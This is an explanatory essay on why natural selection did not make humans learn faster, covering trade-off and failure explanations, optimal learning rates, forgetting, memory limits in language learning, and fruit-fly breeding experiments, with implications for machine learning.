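# Why evolution did not make humans learn faster, and what that implies for machines

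## What does the argument claim, and what counts as learning fast?

An animal learns when it uses information from experience to change what it does later. Learning is very widespread. Even *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons, learns to avoid bacteria that have made it sick (The New York Times, 2008). Humans learn far more than other species, but they need repetition, forget much of what they study, and become less adaptable with age.

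There are two main ways to explain such limits. On the trade-off reading, natural selection kept them because the drawbacks of faster learning would have outweighed its benefits. On the failure reading, evolution could not reach anything better, or has not done so yet. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to improve a human brain or build a machine that learns faster than a person, because faster learning is more likely to bring serious drawbacks if the trade-off reading is right.

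Both readings are puzzling because learning seems useful. In one study that the newspaper described, fast-learning bumblebee colonies collected up to 40% more nectar than slow ones. Tadeusz Kawecki, an evolutionary biologist who breeds fruit flies for learning ability, asked "why have most animals remained dumb?" if being smart is so great. A lack of inherited differences does not explain this in his flies. Nepoux, Babin and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster*, crossed twelve inbred lines from a Swiss population in every combination and trained the offspring to avoid an odour that came with a mechanical shock. Depending on the line, flies made the right choice 73% to 83% of the time, and genes accounted for a substantial part of the difference, so selection had inherited variation to act on.

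Natural selection acts on a trait when individuals differ in it, offspring inherit some of the difference, and the difference affects how many offspring an individual leaves. Fitness is an organism's expected contribution of offspring to later generations. Field biologists usually approximate it by counting the offspring an animal produces over its lifetime (Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues, 2025, *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition*).

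In a trade-off, improving one trait worsens another. A bigger brain, for example, uses more energy, which leaves less for everything else. An evolutionary constraint is anything that stops selection from producing a fitter variant, such as a material no body can make, a mutation that never occurred, or too few generations. Selection also works mostly by small steps, so a population can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse although a larger change could make it better.

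### Four meanings of learning speed

"Learning fast" can mean at least four things, and the argument comes out differently depending on which one somebody has in mind.

Sample efficiency is speed per example: how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on why AI systems need so much training data, treats it as one definition of intelligence. Speed per hour counts elapsed time instead, however many examples that time contains. Speed per unit of energy counts what the learner spends. The learning rate is something else again, a setting inside the learner. It is the fraction of each new error by which the learner corrects its current estimate:

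new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (observation − old estimate)

A learner with a learning rate of 1 replaces its old estimate with the latest observation, while one with a rate of 0.1 moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward that observation.

Learning can be fast by one measure and slow by another. Suppose a girl hears the word "heron" on four walks, a week apart, and knows it after the fourth. Her brother learns it in one afternoon at a bird reserve, after hearing it forty times. She was ten times as sample-efficient, but he learned the word in hours rather than weeks. If his memory fades within days and hers lasts, his may also have taken less energy to form. Now suppose a younger brother completely revises his idea of a heron every time he hears the word. His learning rate is as high as it can go, but when an uncle points at a stork and says "heron", he abandons what he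 knew. He may therefore need more examples than either sibling to identify herons reliably.

Experiments also show that learning in fewer trials does not always mean learning in less time. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught thirsty mice that a short tone meant sugar water was coming. Mice that waited about a minute between trials needed 94 trials on average before they began licking at the tone, while mice that waited ten minutes needed about nine. Total training time was statistically the same for both groups, between one and a half and two hours. With intervals of 30 and 300 seconds, the mice needed 176 and 17 trials, again a roughly tenfold difference.

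The mice given widely spaced examples learned ten times faster per example, but both groups learned at the same rate per hour. This complicates any simple version of the puzzle, because a mouse that takes 94 examples to learn something has a brain that can learn it from nine. Needing 94 is therefore not the limit of what mouse neurons can do. If these mice have a limit, it looks more like a limit on how much they can learn per hour.

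Energy use is also distinct from the other measures. According to *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it*, fruit flies have a long-lasting form of memory and another that uses less energy but usually fades within four days. Flies that formed the long-lasting kind died about 20% sooner when experimenters then starved them, while forming the other kind had no significant effect on lifespan.

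van Rossum and Pache (2024), in *Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning*, found a similar split in artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. They trained networks of different sizes to recognise handwritten digits with 95% accuracy. By their fitted curves, a network with a hundred times as many units in its middle layer needs only about a third as many training examples, but it makes roughly thirty times as many adjustments along the way. If each adjustment costs energy, the quicker learner is much the more expensive one. The best learning rate also depended on the goal. An intermediate rate gave the shortest training, whereas very low rates gave the smallest total change in the connections. These networks are a loose model of a brain, and the energy figures rest on an assumption about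 what costs energy, but they do show that "faster" and "cheaper" can point to different designs.

Most animal studies don't isolate any of the four. Nepoux and colleagues gave every fly three rounds of training and tested it a few minutes later. Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019), in *What are the costs of learning?*, gave parasitic wasps one training session and tested them after 24 hours. They suspect that their best performers combined a high learning rate with quick formation of medium-term memory. Both designs come closest to measuring speed per example, but their results also depend partly on memory.

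How fast an animal learns also depends on what it is learning. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers made some cues more reliable than others for 40 generations of fruit flies. The flies evolved greater sensitivity to the more reliable cues. Selection can evidently make an animal learn some things faster without making it a faster learner in general.

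### From Algernon's Law to the optimality challenge

Biologists have long treated cognitive abilities as a balance of benefits and drawbacks, an idea that Liefting and colleagues credit to Johnston. The version that people now apply to AI came from a separate debate about whether medicine could make humans smarter.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for warnings about AI, wrote a web page in November 1996 about raising human intelligence by brain surgery, and revised it in February 1999. In *Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) stated the law: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The law is named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically boosted intelligence does not last.

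Yudkowsky's derivation starts from the recent and enormous growth of the human brain. He reasoned that because most of the brain's mechanisms are young, few of them should depend on one another so heavily that further evolution would be difficult. The major natural mutations also seem to have occurred already. So if a simple mutation would greatly increase intelligence and people still lack it, the mutation must have side effects that outweigh the benefit.

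The argument requires the brain to be young enough that its parts are not yet locked together, but old enough for selection to have tried all the simple improvements. Recent growth supports the first claim and, if anything, counts against the second. Yudkowsky did allow for "a slow, upward crawl of the average IQ", and called the law a tool for people who want to enhance brains, not a physical law like the speed limit of light. He also listed ways around it. An engineer could install a package of changes that are each harmful alone but helpful together, which evolution would need eons to assemble. A person might accept a general loss in exchange for one outstanding ability. Selection also favors what is good for a person's genes, which is not always good for the person.

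In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg turned the assertion into a question, which they called the evolutionary optimality challenge: if a proposed change to the human body would be an improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" A good answer makes the proposal more plausible, while a proposal without one deserves suspicion because the change may have a hidden drawback. Hills and Hertwig asked much the same question in the title of a 2011 paper, *Why Aren't We Smarter Already*.

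An updated version, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, sorts the possible answers into three groups:

- Altered trade-offs: the balance that suited our ancestors no longer suits us. The brain makes up about 2% of body weight and uses about 20% of the body's energy, which was a serious burden when food was scarce. For people with plenty to eat, a brain that burned more calories might be a bargain.
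- Evolutionary incapacity: the improvement would have helped our ancestors, but evolution had no way to produce it, or had not got there yet. Silicon chips might have been a useful addition to a brain, and no animal can grow one.
- Value discordance: the change is good for us and bad for our genes. Contraception is the obvious case.

Evolutionary incapacity is the easiest answer to misuse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that showing evolution lacked one particular tool is not enough. If evolution could have produced the same effect another way, we still need to explain why it didn't. For example, faster learning does not obviously require silicon hardware, which biology may be unable to produce.

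The closest they come to discussing learning is a hypothetical pill that improves long-term memory. If nobody can point to a changed trade-off, or to anything that stopped evolution from providing better memory by itself, one should expect the pill to reduce fitness somehow. The pill passes the test if the likely harm is something a person would gladly accept. If nobody can guess the harm, that is a reason for caution, since it could be a serious side effect that shows up late.

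The argument does not assume that evolution is a perfect designer, though Powell and Buchanan criticised the original chapter for assuming this. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the purpose is to find where evolution falls short, and that someone who overrates evolution will merely get too many false alarms. That reply works when people use the argument to screen medical proposals, but not when they cite human limits as positive evidence that faster learning has drawbacks, because a false alarm is then a wrong conclusion.

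### The argument step by step

Set out as premises, with the extension to machines at the end, the argument runs:

1. Human ancestors differed in how fast they learned, and their offspring inherited part of the difference.
2. Other things being equal, an ancestor who learned faster would have left more offspring.
3. Mutation could produce faster learners by steps that selection could build on, and there was enough time for those variants to spread.
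4. Selection makes variants that raise fitness on balance more common.
5. Human learning nevertheless stopped at its present speed.
6. So other things were not equal: faster learning carried costs that cancelled its benefits.
7. The same costs would fall on a machine that learned faster.
8. So a machine cannot learn much faster than a person without paying a comparable price.

On the failure reading, premise 3 is false. Someone can also reject premise 2 without taking either side, since faster learning may have brought little benefit. Where it brings none, its absence is not evidence that it has a drawback. *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* warns against the "seductive sentiment that learning is always good", and argues that evolution keeps adjusting the balance between learning and instinct. For example, a bee species that feeds on one kind of flower can find it by fixed cues, while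 a species that visits many kinds, each with its own shape and season, benefits more from learning.

Premise 1 seems well supported in the laboratory but less so in the wild. Sol and colleagues report that spatial memory is highly heritable in mountain chickadees, which survive the winter on food they have hidden. But they also report that studies of Australian magpies and of the toutouwai, a New Zealand robin, found no significant heritable variation in learning.

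*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), a speculative essay about AI, uses birds to challenge the idea that human brains are close to the best possible. Bird brains are much more efficient for their size than primate brains, and bird neurons use about a third as much glucose as mammalian ones. This comparison concerns energy and size, not how many examples a brain needs to learn, and birds vary greatly in how quickly they learn. Pigeons, for example, need more trials than crows to form an association. Still, the efficiency of bird brains is hard to reconcile with the view that evolution had already found every saving available to a mammal.

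Premise 7 is a separate claim that neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom and his co-authors made in these works. They were discussing changes to a human body that leave the skull, the blood supply and the rest of the brain in place. Machines aren't limited by the width of a birth canal or by winter food shortages, so constraints of that kind give no reason to expect them to learn slowly. A constraint that comes from the nature of learning itself would apply to machines too. For instance, if new learning tends to damage old learning in any system that stores both in the same connections, engineers have to deal with that problem as well. Getting from step 6 to step 8 therefore requires knowing which constraints kept humans from evolving to learn faster.

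### What the two readings predict

The trade-off and failure readings disagree about where the population sits on the curve of net fitness against learning speed. Write *s* for learning speed, *B(s)* for the fitness it adds and *C(s)* for the fitness it takes away, so that net fitness is *B(s)* − *C(s)*. On the trade-off reading, the population is at the top of this curve, where a little more speed would add as much fitness as it takes away. On the failure reading, either more speed would still raise net fitness but something prevents the increase, or the population is on a low peak and cannot reach a higher one. The failure reading's predictions therefore depend on which of these happened.

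| | Animals bred to learn faster | Fitness in the wild | When someone removes a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | They learn faster, get worse at something else, and drift back once breeding stops | Fast learners do no better than average ones | Something else gets worse |
| Failure: missing mutations | Breeding achieves little | Fast learners leave more offspring, but the offspring are no faster | Learning improves without a matching loss |
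| Failure: not enough time | They learn faster at no cost, and stay that way | Fast learners leave more offspring, and the population slowly speeds up | Learning improves without a matching loss |
| Failure: local optimum | As for a trade-off | As for a trade-off | Small changes do harm, but a large enough one helps |

The bottom row is the hard one to test, because breeding experiments and field studies explore small differences around the present design. If small changes can't improve a mediocre design, it looks the same in these studies as the best possible one. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the human appendix as an example from outside the brain. A surgeon can remove it in one step, but shrinking it gradually would produce smaller appendixes that are more prone to infection. Selection may therefore have kept the organ, even though having none might have been better.

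Breeding tests also have limits. Liefting and colleagues distinguish the disadvantage of having a learning ability, which affects an animal even if it never learns anything, from the disadvantage of using it. If having the ability to learn fast is a disadvantage, fast learning should decline over the generations once the experimenter stops selecting for it. But an animal with nothing to learn in its cage suffers little from using the ability, and one with unlimited food may not suffer from either disadvantage. Even if the bred animals do worse in some other trait, that doesn't prove a trade-off, because traits can be negatively linked for reasons other than competition for resources, as *Nematode mind* cautions. A failure to breed better learners is also ambiguous. *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* reports one such failure in fruit flies,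 but earlier researchers had succeeded in the same species with a different test, so the flies very probably had some heritable variation in learning.

The trade-off reading predicts that modest differences in learning will barely affect fitness, because fitness changes little near the peak of the curve. Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, gathered 211 measured relationships between cognition and fitness from 45 studies of 26 species, and more than 70% were not statistically significant. This fits the prediction, but small and noisy studies would give the same result even if fast learners had a real advantage. According to Sol and colleagues, most such studies last only two or three years, and many follow few animals.

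The two readings can also both be right, about different limits. The limit on brain size at birth was a trade-off. Before modern obstetrics, a baby's head had to fit through a birth canal that upright walking had kept narrow, so a larger brain put mother and child at greater risk. The human brain's lack of silicon is also a limit, but we can't infer from it whether silicon would have helped.

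## Can a learner be too fast, or remember too much?

Some limits on learning would be worth keeping even if learning used no energy and took no time. In the notation of the last section, if *C(s)* were zero at every speed, selection might still favor a speed below the maximum, because the benefit *B(s)* can start to fall as *s* increases. Whether it does depends on what kind of speed *s* measures. When *C(s)* is zero, greater sample efficiency always helps, but raising the learning rate beyond a certain point makes a learner's estimates worse.

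### The best learning rate

Suppose a bird keeps track of how much food a patch of ground yields. The true yield moves up or down each day by a random step with variance *q* (variance is the average squared size of a random change or error). Each day the bird finds the true yield plus luck, which has variance *r*. It updates its estimate by the rule from the last section, with learning rate *a*.

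A low learning rate averages out luck, but it also gives weight to old days when the yield was different. Raising the rate lets the learner keep up as the yield drifts, but also makes it mistake luck for real change.

To find the best compromise, let *P* be the variance of the bird's error just before a new observation. The worse the existing estimate is compared with the observation, the more weight the observation deserves:

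*a* = *P* / (*P* + *r*)

Updating at this rate reduces the error variance by *aP*, and the next day's drift adds *q* back. In the long run the two cancel out, so *aP* = *q*, and solving for *P* gives:

*P* = (*q* + √(*q*² + 4*qr*)) / 2

Engineers call this method the Kalman filter. If *q* = 1 and *r* = 12, the square root is 7, so *P* = 4 and *a* = 4/16 = 0.25. The ideal learner moves a quarter of the way toward each new observation.

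A bird with some other fixed rate ends up with an error variance, after each update, of:

*V* = [(1 − *a*)²*q* + *a*²*r*] / [1 − (1 − *a*)²]

The first term in the numerator is error from drift that the bird failed to track, and the second is error from chance variation in what it observed. The table compares four birds that each start with a single observation, which gives an initial error variance of 12.

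| Learning rate | Long-run error variance | Further observations needed to reach 5 | Further observations needed to reach 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 20 | never |
| 0.25 | 3.0 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 2 | never |
| 1 | 12 | never | never |

The bird with a rate of 1 changes its estimate fastest, but that estimate never becomes more accurate than it was on the first day. The bird with a rate of 0.5 gets to a rough estimate soonest but never reaches a good one. The moderate rate is best for getting an accurate estimate from few examples. But an experimenter who judged learning by how much behaviour changed after one trial would pick the bird with a rate of 1 as the best learner of the four.

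The best rate rises to 0.5 if luck plays a smaller part, so that *r* = 2. It also rises to 0.5 if *r* stays at 12 but the yield drifts more, so that *q* = 6. If the yield never changes, the bird should average everything it has seen, giving the *n*th observation a weight of 1/*n*.

A learner can also do better by changing its rate as it goes. In the original case, a bird that starts knowing nothing should use rates of about 1, 0.52, 0.38 and 0.31 for its first four observations, then settle toward 0.25. This bird reaches an error variance of 4 one observation sooner than the bird with a fixed rate of 0.25. So a learning rate that falls with experience is not in itself a defect, and becoming less adaptable with age is not necessarily one either.

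### Do animals use the right rate?

A real animal has to work out how quickly its world is changing. Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, tested whether people can do this. Eighteen volunteers repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct on each trial. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, one colour was correct 80% of the time, but the two colours swapped roles every 30 or 40 trials. Half the volunteers had the volatile phase first.

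People's learning rates, which the researchers inferred from their choices, were reliably higher in the volatile phase. The researchers also built an ideal learner that estimated the chance of each colour and how volatile that chance was. Its learning rates fell within one standard error of the human average in both phases. Although its learning rates were not tuned, it predicted people's choices better than simpler models whose learning rates the researchers had tuned to each person.

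Other experiments found similar results. In *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, average learning rates were 0.39 with no volatility, 0.55 with low and 0.75 with high. *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards* reports that people keep separate learning rates for wins and losses, and raise the rate for whichever is currently more informative. *Uncertainty in action-value estimation affects both action choice and learning rate* reports that rats had higher learning rates in the first ten trials of a block than in the last ten, as an ideal learner would after a change. *Basic reversal-learning capacity in flies suggests rudiments of complex cognition* (Foley, Marjoram and Nuzhdin, 2017) found that fruit flies reversed a preference faster than they had first formed it.

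This matters for the argument about evolution because a rate that people can raise within a few dozen trials cannot be the fastest their neurons allow. When people learn slowly in a stable task, they are using a setting that suits the task. If anything, the figure of 0.39 looks too high. When nothing is changing, the ideal rate falls toward zero as observations accumulate, so those volunteers may have been learning too fast. (The comparison is rough, since a single fitted rate also covers the early trials, when a high rate is right.)

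These experiments mostly vary drift, which is only half of the formula. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* describes a task in which 70 people faced separate changes in volatility and noise. An ideal learner gives each outcome more weight when volatility is high and less when noise is high. That requires telling the two apart, but either can cause a run of surprising outcomes. As the title indicates, people's estimates are approximate.

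Drift might also explain part of the spacing effect in Burke and colleagues' mice, which needed about a tenth as many trials when the trials came ten times further apart. A longer wait gives the world more time to change, so each new observation should count for more. But ten times as much drift raises the best learning rate by at most the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times, so something else must account for the rest of the effect.

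### When is it worth learning at all?

Whether an animal should learn something or be born knowing it also depends on how its environment changes. David Stephens's influential 1991 model separates change between generations from change within a lifetime. If a berry is poisonous in every generation, selection can produce an innate aversion to it, and no animal has to get sick to find out. Learning which berries are safe is useless if an animal can't use today's safe berries to predict tomorrow's. Learning is most valuable when conditions differ from one generation to the next but stay the same long enough within a lifetime for an animal to use what it has learned.

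Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, describe a consensus that the predictability and timescale of change are crucial. They add that this idea is hard to test by comparing species, because researchers have to guess what each species' past was like. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, likewise complain of having "few hard facts about how learning evolves".

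Fruit flies breed quickly enough that experimenters can control their evolutionary history instead of guessing at it. In the selection experiment on reliable cues from the last section, Dunlap and Stephens paired a nasty taste with a colour or an odour. *Origins of Knowledge* counts the result as support for the idea that the reliability of past associations shapes what a species learns easily. If so, an animal may be slow to learn something simply because its ancestors had little use for it.

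### Interference and the brain's two learning systems

So far the learner has had only one thing to keep track of. But a brain stores many things in overlapping sets of connections, so new learning can damage what it learned before, which is called interference.

Suppose a learner predicts whether a bird can fly by adding up weights for the features it sees, with 1 meaning yes and 0 meaning no. It has learned from robins to give feathers and a red breast a weight of 0.5 each. Then it meets a penguin, which has feathers and a white belly. The white belly has no weight yet, so the learner predicts 0.5, but the right answer is 0. To fix the error in one step, it subtracts 0.25 from the weights for feathers and white belly. It is now right about penguins, but its prediction for robins has dropped from 1 to 0.75, because robins have feathers too. If it had made only a tenth of the correction,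 its prediction for robins would still be 0.975.

Mixing the examples solves the problem. If the learner sees another robin and then another penguin, its prediction for robins recovers to 0.94, and with further alternation both predictions become correct. The learner gradually shifts weight from feathers, which both birds have, to the features that distinguish them. It could avoid interference by using entirely separate connections for each kind of bird, but then nothing it knew about robins would help it with the next feathered animal.

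In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995), McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed that mammals deal with this by having two systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep inside the brain, stores a new experience quickly. Later it reactivates the memory in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and each reactivation changes the connections there a little. Old memories consist of many such small changes. This would explain why damage to the hippocampal system disrupts recent memories but leaves old ones intact.

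McClelland and colleagues argue that the neocortex has to learn slowly, and from interleaved examples, to discover the structure that many experiences share. The hippocampus can learn fast without disturbing that structure. O'Reilly and Norman, in *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory*, point out that far fewer cells are active at a time in the hippocampus than in the neocortex, so two memories are less likely to overlap there. McClelland and Goddard, in *Considerations arising from a complementary learning systems perspective on hippocampus and neocortex*, describe the hippocampus as replaying new episodes between ongoing experiences, which is much like alternating the robins and penguins.

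If this theory is right, the neocortex learns slowly because that is how it finds general patterns, not because it lacks energy or better materials. The same animal has other tissue that can store an event after one exposure. This would support the trade-off reading, but not all neuroscientists accept the theory, and part of the case for it comes from artificial networks that learn by adjusting shared connections. Slow learning may be best for systems of that kind but unnecessary in a quite different design, in which case the brain would be at a local optimum.

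### Why forget?

In the update rule, learning involves forgetting, because each new observation shrinks the influence of all the earlier ones. At the best learning rate, 0.25, an observation from ten days ago counts for about 6% as much as today's. The bird would do worse if it gave that old observation more weight, because the yield has drifted since then.

Brains also seem to forget more than they have to. *Forgetting Enhances Episodic Control With Structured Memories* cites evidence that mammals could store far more memories of events than they do, and that various molecular and cellular mechanisms actively promote forgetting. When researchers interfere with these mechanisms, animals remember things they would otherwise have lost. Lack of storage space therefore seems unlikely to explain this kind of forgetting. Some people with exceptional memory for their own lives consider it a burden.

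In a 2017 review, Blake Richards and Paul Frankland argued that the purpose of memory is to help an animal make good decisions, and that forgetting contributes in two ways. It weakens outdated information, as in the example of the bird. It also helps prevent overfitting, which means treating accidental details of particular examples as part of the general pattern. For example, someone bitten by a brown dog outside a bakery is better off learning that strange dogs can bite than learning to avoid bakeries.

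A learner doesn't strictly need to forget in order to adapt to new conditions. If it kept every memory with its date, it could give old ones less weight and still have them if the old conditions returned. An ideal learner also wouldn't need to forget to avoid overfitting, at least in principle, because it could ignore any detail that doesn't help. Extra memories do harm only when a learner can't tell which ones to ignore, or when searching through them takes too long. Real brains probably have both problems. Forgetting makes up for these problems, so a learner without them might not need it.

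### Is a weak memory good for finding patterns?

A stronger claim is that poor memory helps people to generalise. The psychologist Elissa Newport proposed a version of this, called "less is more", around 1990. Children usually end up better at a language than people who start as adults, although adults have better memories. Newport suggested that children succeed because they take in only small pieces of what they hear, which makes it easier to work out what each piece does.

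The most famous support for the idea comes from Elman (1993), *Learning and development in neural networks*. Elman began by asking why selection has not shortened childhood, since a long one leaves the young vulnerable and ties up the adults who look after them. He answered that immaturity might help with learning.

Elman trained a small neural network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. Many of the sentences had clauses inside clauses, such as "boys who chase dogs see girls", and the network had to make each verb agree with the right noun. It failed when Elman trained it on the full language from the start, but succeeded when he began with 10,000 simple sentences and raised the share of complex ones in stages, from none to all.

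Children don't hear such carefully graded language, so Elman then stopped grading the sentences and limited the network's memory instead. At first he wiped its record of the preceding words after every third or fourth word. He lengthened this interval in stages and finally stopped wiping the record. The first stage now took twelve passes through the data instead of five, but the network eventually performed well on new sentences. Elman concluded that limits in early development might even be necessary for learning something as complex as language.

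The result did not hold up well. Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, used a similar network and six versions of a similar language. Some versions had rules of meaning as well as grammar. For example, only humans could walk something, and it had to be a dog. Rohde and Plaut trained 240 networks, half of them on complex sentences from the start. Starting with simple sentences was never better in these experiments, and was worse overall. Its disadvantage grew as they applied the rules of meaning to more of the embedded clauses, which made the language more like English.

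When Rohde and Plaut tried to copy Elman's conditions, using similar settings that included tiny initial connection strengths, networks that started with the full language still had a lower error than those that started small (0.088 against 0.107). But both errors were far higher than the 0.0042 that networks reached with Rohde and Plaut's own settings. Elman's network may therefore have failed because of how he set it up, not because it remembered too much. Rohde and Plaut did find a significant benefit from starting small in one extreme case, where every sentence was complex and the main clause had no connection with the clauses inside it.

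The 1997 experiments simplified the sentences but did not directly test limited memory. Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, tested both restrictions. Neither was necessary for learning, and both hindered it as the language became more English-like.

Studies of people also offer little support for the hypothesis. In some experiments, adults learned a miniature language better when they were given single words before whole sentences, but that is evidence for simpler lessons rather than weaker memories. The review *More is more in language learning* finds "little-to-no evidence of benefits of limited cognitive capacity". Greater capacity is associated with better learning of both first and second languages, and reduced capacity is associated with language disorders in childhood. The review suggests that children may instead have an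 advantage because they know less, so earlier knowledge interferes less with what they are learning.

A more recent experiment supports a modest version of the idea. In *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, Thamma and Heilbron (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on 10 million words, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years. A standard transformer has perfect access to all the recent text it is given, but they made that access fade for words further back.

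Fading memory by itself made the models slightly worse, and they began to misspell words. When the most recent three to seven words did not fade, the models improved. Their accuracy on a grammar test rose by about one percentage point, and by 2.3 points with 100 million words of training text. The improvement in predicting words was consistent but tiny, about the difference between two runs with different random starting points.

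The simplest explanation is that the fading works as a prior, an assumption a learner has before seeing any data. Words mostly depend on other words nearby, and a model with fading memory doesn't have to learn this from the text. Thamma and Heilbron expect the benefit to shrink with much more data, because a model without the limit can then learn it anyway. On this account, a memory limit is useful when examples are scarce and the limit matches how the world works. Fading memory was a handicap when it lacked the short stretch in which the most recent words stay clear.

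### Karpathy's version

In an October 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed that young children forget nearly everything but are superb at picking up languages, while language models can recite Wikipedia pages word for word but are much slower to learn abstract concepts. His guest, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, agreed, and called poor human memory "a feature, not a bug" because it forces us to find patterns. He thought language models are probably distracted by their memories of training text. He wanted to strip out much of this knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" that can reason and look up facts as needed.

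Elman limited how many words the network could retain while processing a sentence, whereas Karpathy was talking about what a model retains after training, so the failure of Elman's result doesn't refute Karpathy. But the contrast between children and language models is weak evidence, because they differ in many other ways, including their senses, their bodies and what they inherit.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, came closer to a test. They looked for components of a language model's connections that matter to many different texts, and others that matter to only a few. They then removed many of the narrowly used components from three layers of a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The model completed almost all of a set of memorised passages exactly before the edit, and 3.4%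 of them afterwards.

On tests of logic, the edited model kept 95% to 106% of its original score, and on questions where the text supplied the answer it kept 93% to 99%. So a model can lose a good deal of its verbatim memory and still reason, as Karpathy hoped. However, it kept only 74% to 86% on questions that relied on stored facts, and 66% to 74% in mathematics. In one word problem, the edited model followed the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

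Removing the memories did little to improve reasoning, which counts against the idea that they were a serious distraction. It did help an image-recognition model trained with random labels on 10% of its pictures. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7% once most of the memorised labels were gone. Memorising wrong answers can evidently be harmful, but that is a much narrower claim than Karpathy's. The experiments also removed memories only after training had finished, so they do not test his central argument that a model unable to memorise so well in the first place would be forced to find better patterns.

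Memorising and generalising may not be rivals. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined language models that had memorised incorrect answers, and found that the memorising relied on the same internal machinery as the general solution, with extra parts added. Trying to suppress memorisation could therefore damage reasoning too.

Theorists also disagree about memorisation. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) cites some researchers who link stronger memorisation to poorer generalisation, and others who consider it important for rare cases. When a learner has seen only one example of something, there may be no pattern to find, and remembering the example is then the only way to get it right next time. An English-speaking child, for example, cannot work out from other verbs that the past tense of "go" is "went".

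## What do faster-learning animals give up?

An animal with a well-suited learning rate still has to build and run the tissue that does the learning. The most direct way to find out what it gives up to do this is to breed a population to learn faster and then look for what else has changed. Researchers need different tests for what animals give up by having the ability and what they give up by using it.

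### Flies bred to learn faster

In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) bred flies that could remember which of two fruits had tasted bitter. In each generation, the flies could lay eggs on a surface made with orange juice or one made with pineapple juice. For three hours, one surface contained quinine, which flies can taste but not smell. The researchers then put out fresh surfaces without quinine. Flies that remembered the bitter fruit laid their eggs on the other one, and only those eggs founded the next generation. The bitter fruit alternated between generations, so a population could not succeed by evolving a fixed preference for one fruit.

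At the start, the flies showed no detectable learning in this test. Kawecki recounts in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* that within two dozen generations all the selected populations learned well, while populations bred without selection still showed none. With enough training the unselected flies could reach similar scores, so the main difference was how quickly the flies learned. The selected flies also remembered for longer, with a preference still detectable after three hours, whereas the unselected flies lost most of theirs within one. They were also better at avoiding an odour paired with violent shaking, although nobody had bred them for that.

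So it was not a lack of suitable genes that had kept these flies from learning faster. The genes were already in the population, and two dozen fly generations can take less than a year. (An attempt to breed directly for the odour-and-shaking task failed, as Kawecki mentions.)

In a 2003 experiment, Mery and Kawecki found that larvae of the flies selected for learning ability competed less well when food was very short. These larvae were too young to have faced the fruit problem, so the disadvantage came from having the ability rather than using it.

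Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that populations selected for learning had lives that were 15% shorter on average than those of unselected populations, and were slightly less fertile late in life. But the two groups did not differ in survival from egg to adult, rate of development, or tolerance of dry conditions.

The link also appears when flies are selected for survival rather than for learning. Burger and colleagues found that flies from populations selected for long life learned almost 40% worse than normal when young, though not when old. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that flies also became worse learners as they adapted to poor food. We would not expect these results if the link existed only because harmful genes happened to spread alongside the learning genes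 in one experiment.

The shorter lifespan may not matter enough in nature to explain why wild flies learn slowly. Suppose a fly could live 50 days in a laboratory bottle, but in the wild has a 10% chance of being killed each day. A 15% cut would lower its maximum lifespan to about 42 days, but only about 1% of wild flies would live that long. Losing the competition for food as a larva is far more serious, because a larva that starves leaves no offspring. If either cost keeps wild flies from learning faster, it is probably being worse at competing for food as larvae.

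Some studies find no such costs, or even the opposite. Nepoux and colleagues, whose crosses showed that learning is heritable in Swiss flies, also raised larvae on food with a tenth of the usual yeast and infected adults with dangerous bacteria. Genes for better learning were not linked to worse results on either test. But with only 12 fly lines, a correlation had to exceed about 0.58 to be significant. They could easily have missed a moderate cost. Khan, Lkhagva and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic association of intelligence with longevity in Drosophila melanogaster*, linked intelligence to longer life in flies and attributed both to a more stable genome. *Honeybee Associative Learning Performance and Metabolic Stress Resilience Are Positively Associated* reports a similar pattern in bees.

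Positive links like these can coexist with a trade-off. People who spend more on housing have less left for cars, but rich people tend to have both bigger houses and better cars. Similarly, an animal with few harmful mutations may learn well and live long, even though it would live longer if it learned less well. Breeding experiments are less likely to miss such a trade-off because the selected and unselected populations start from the same stock.

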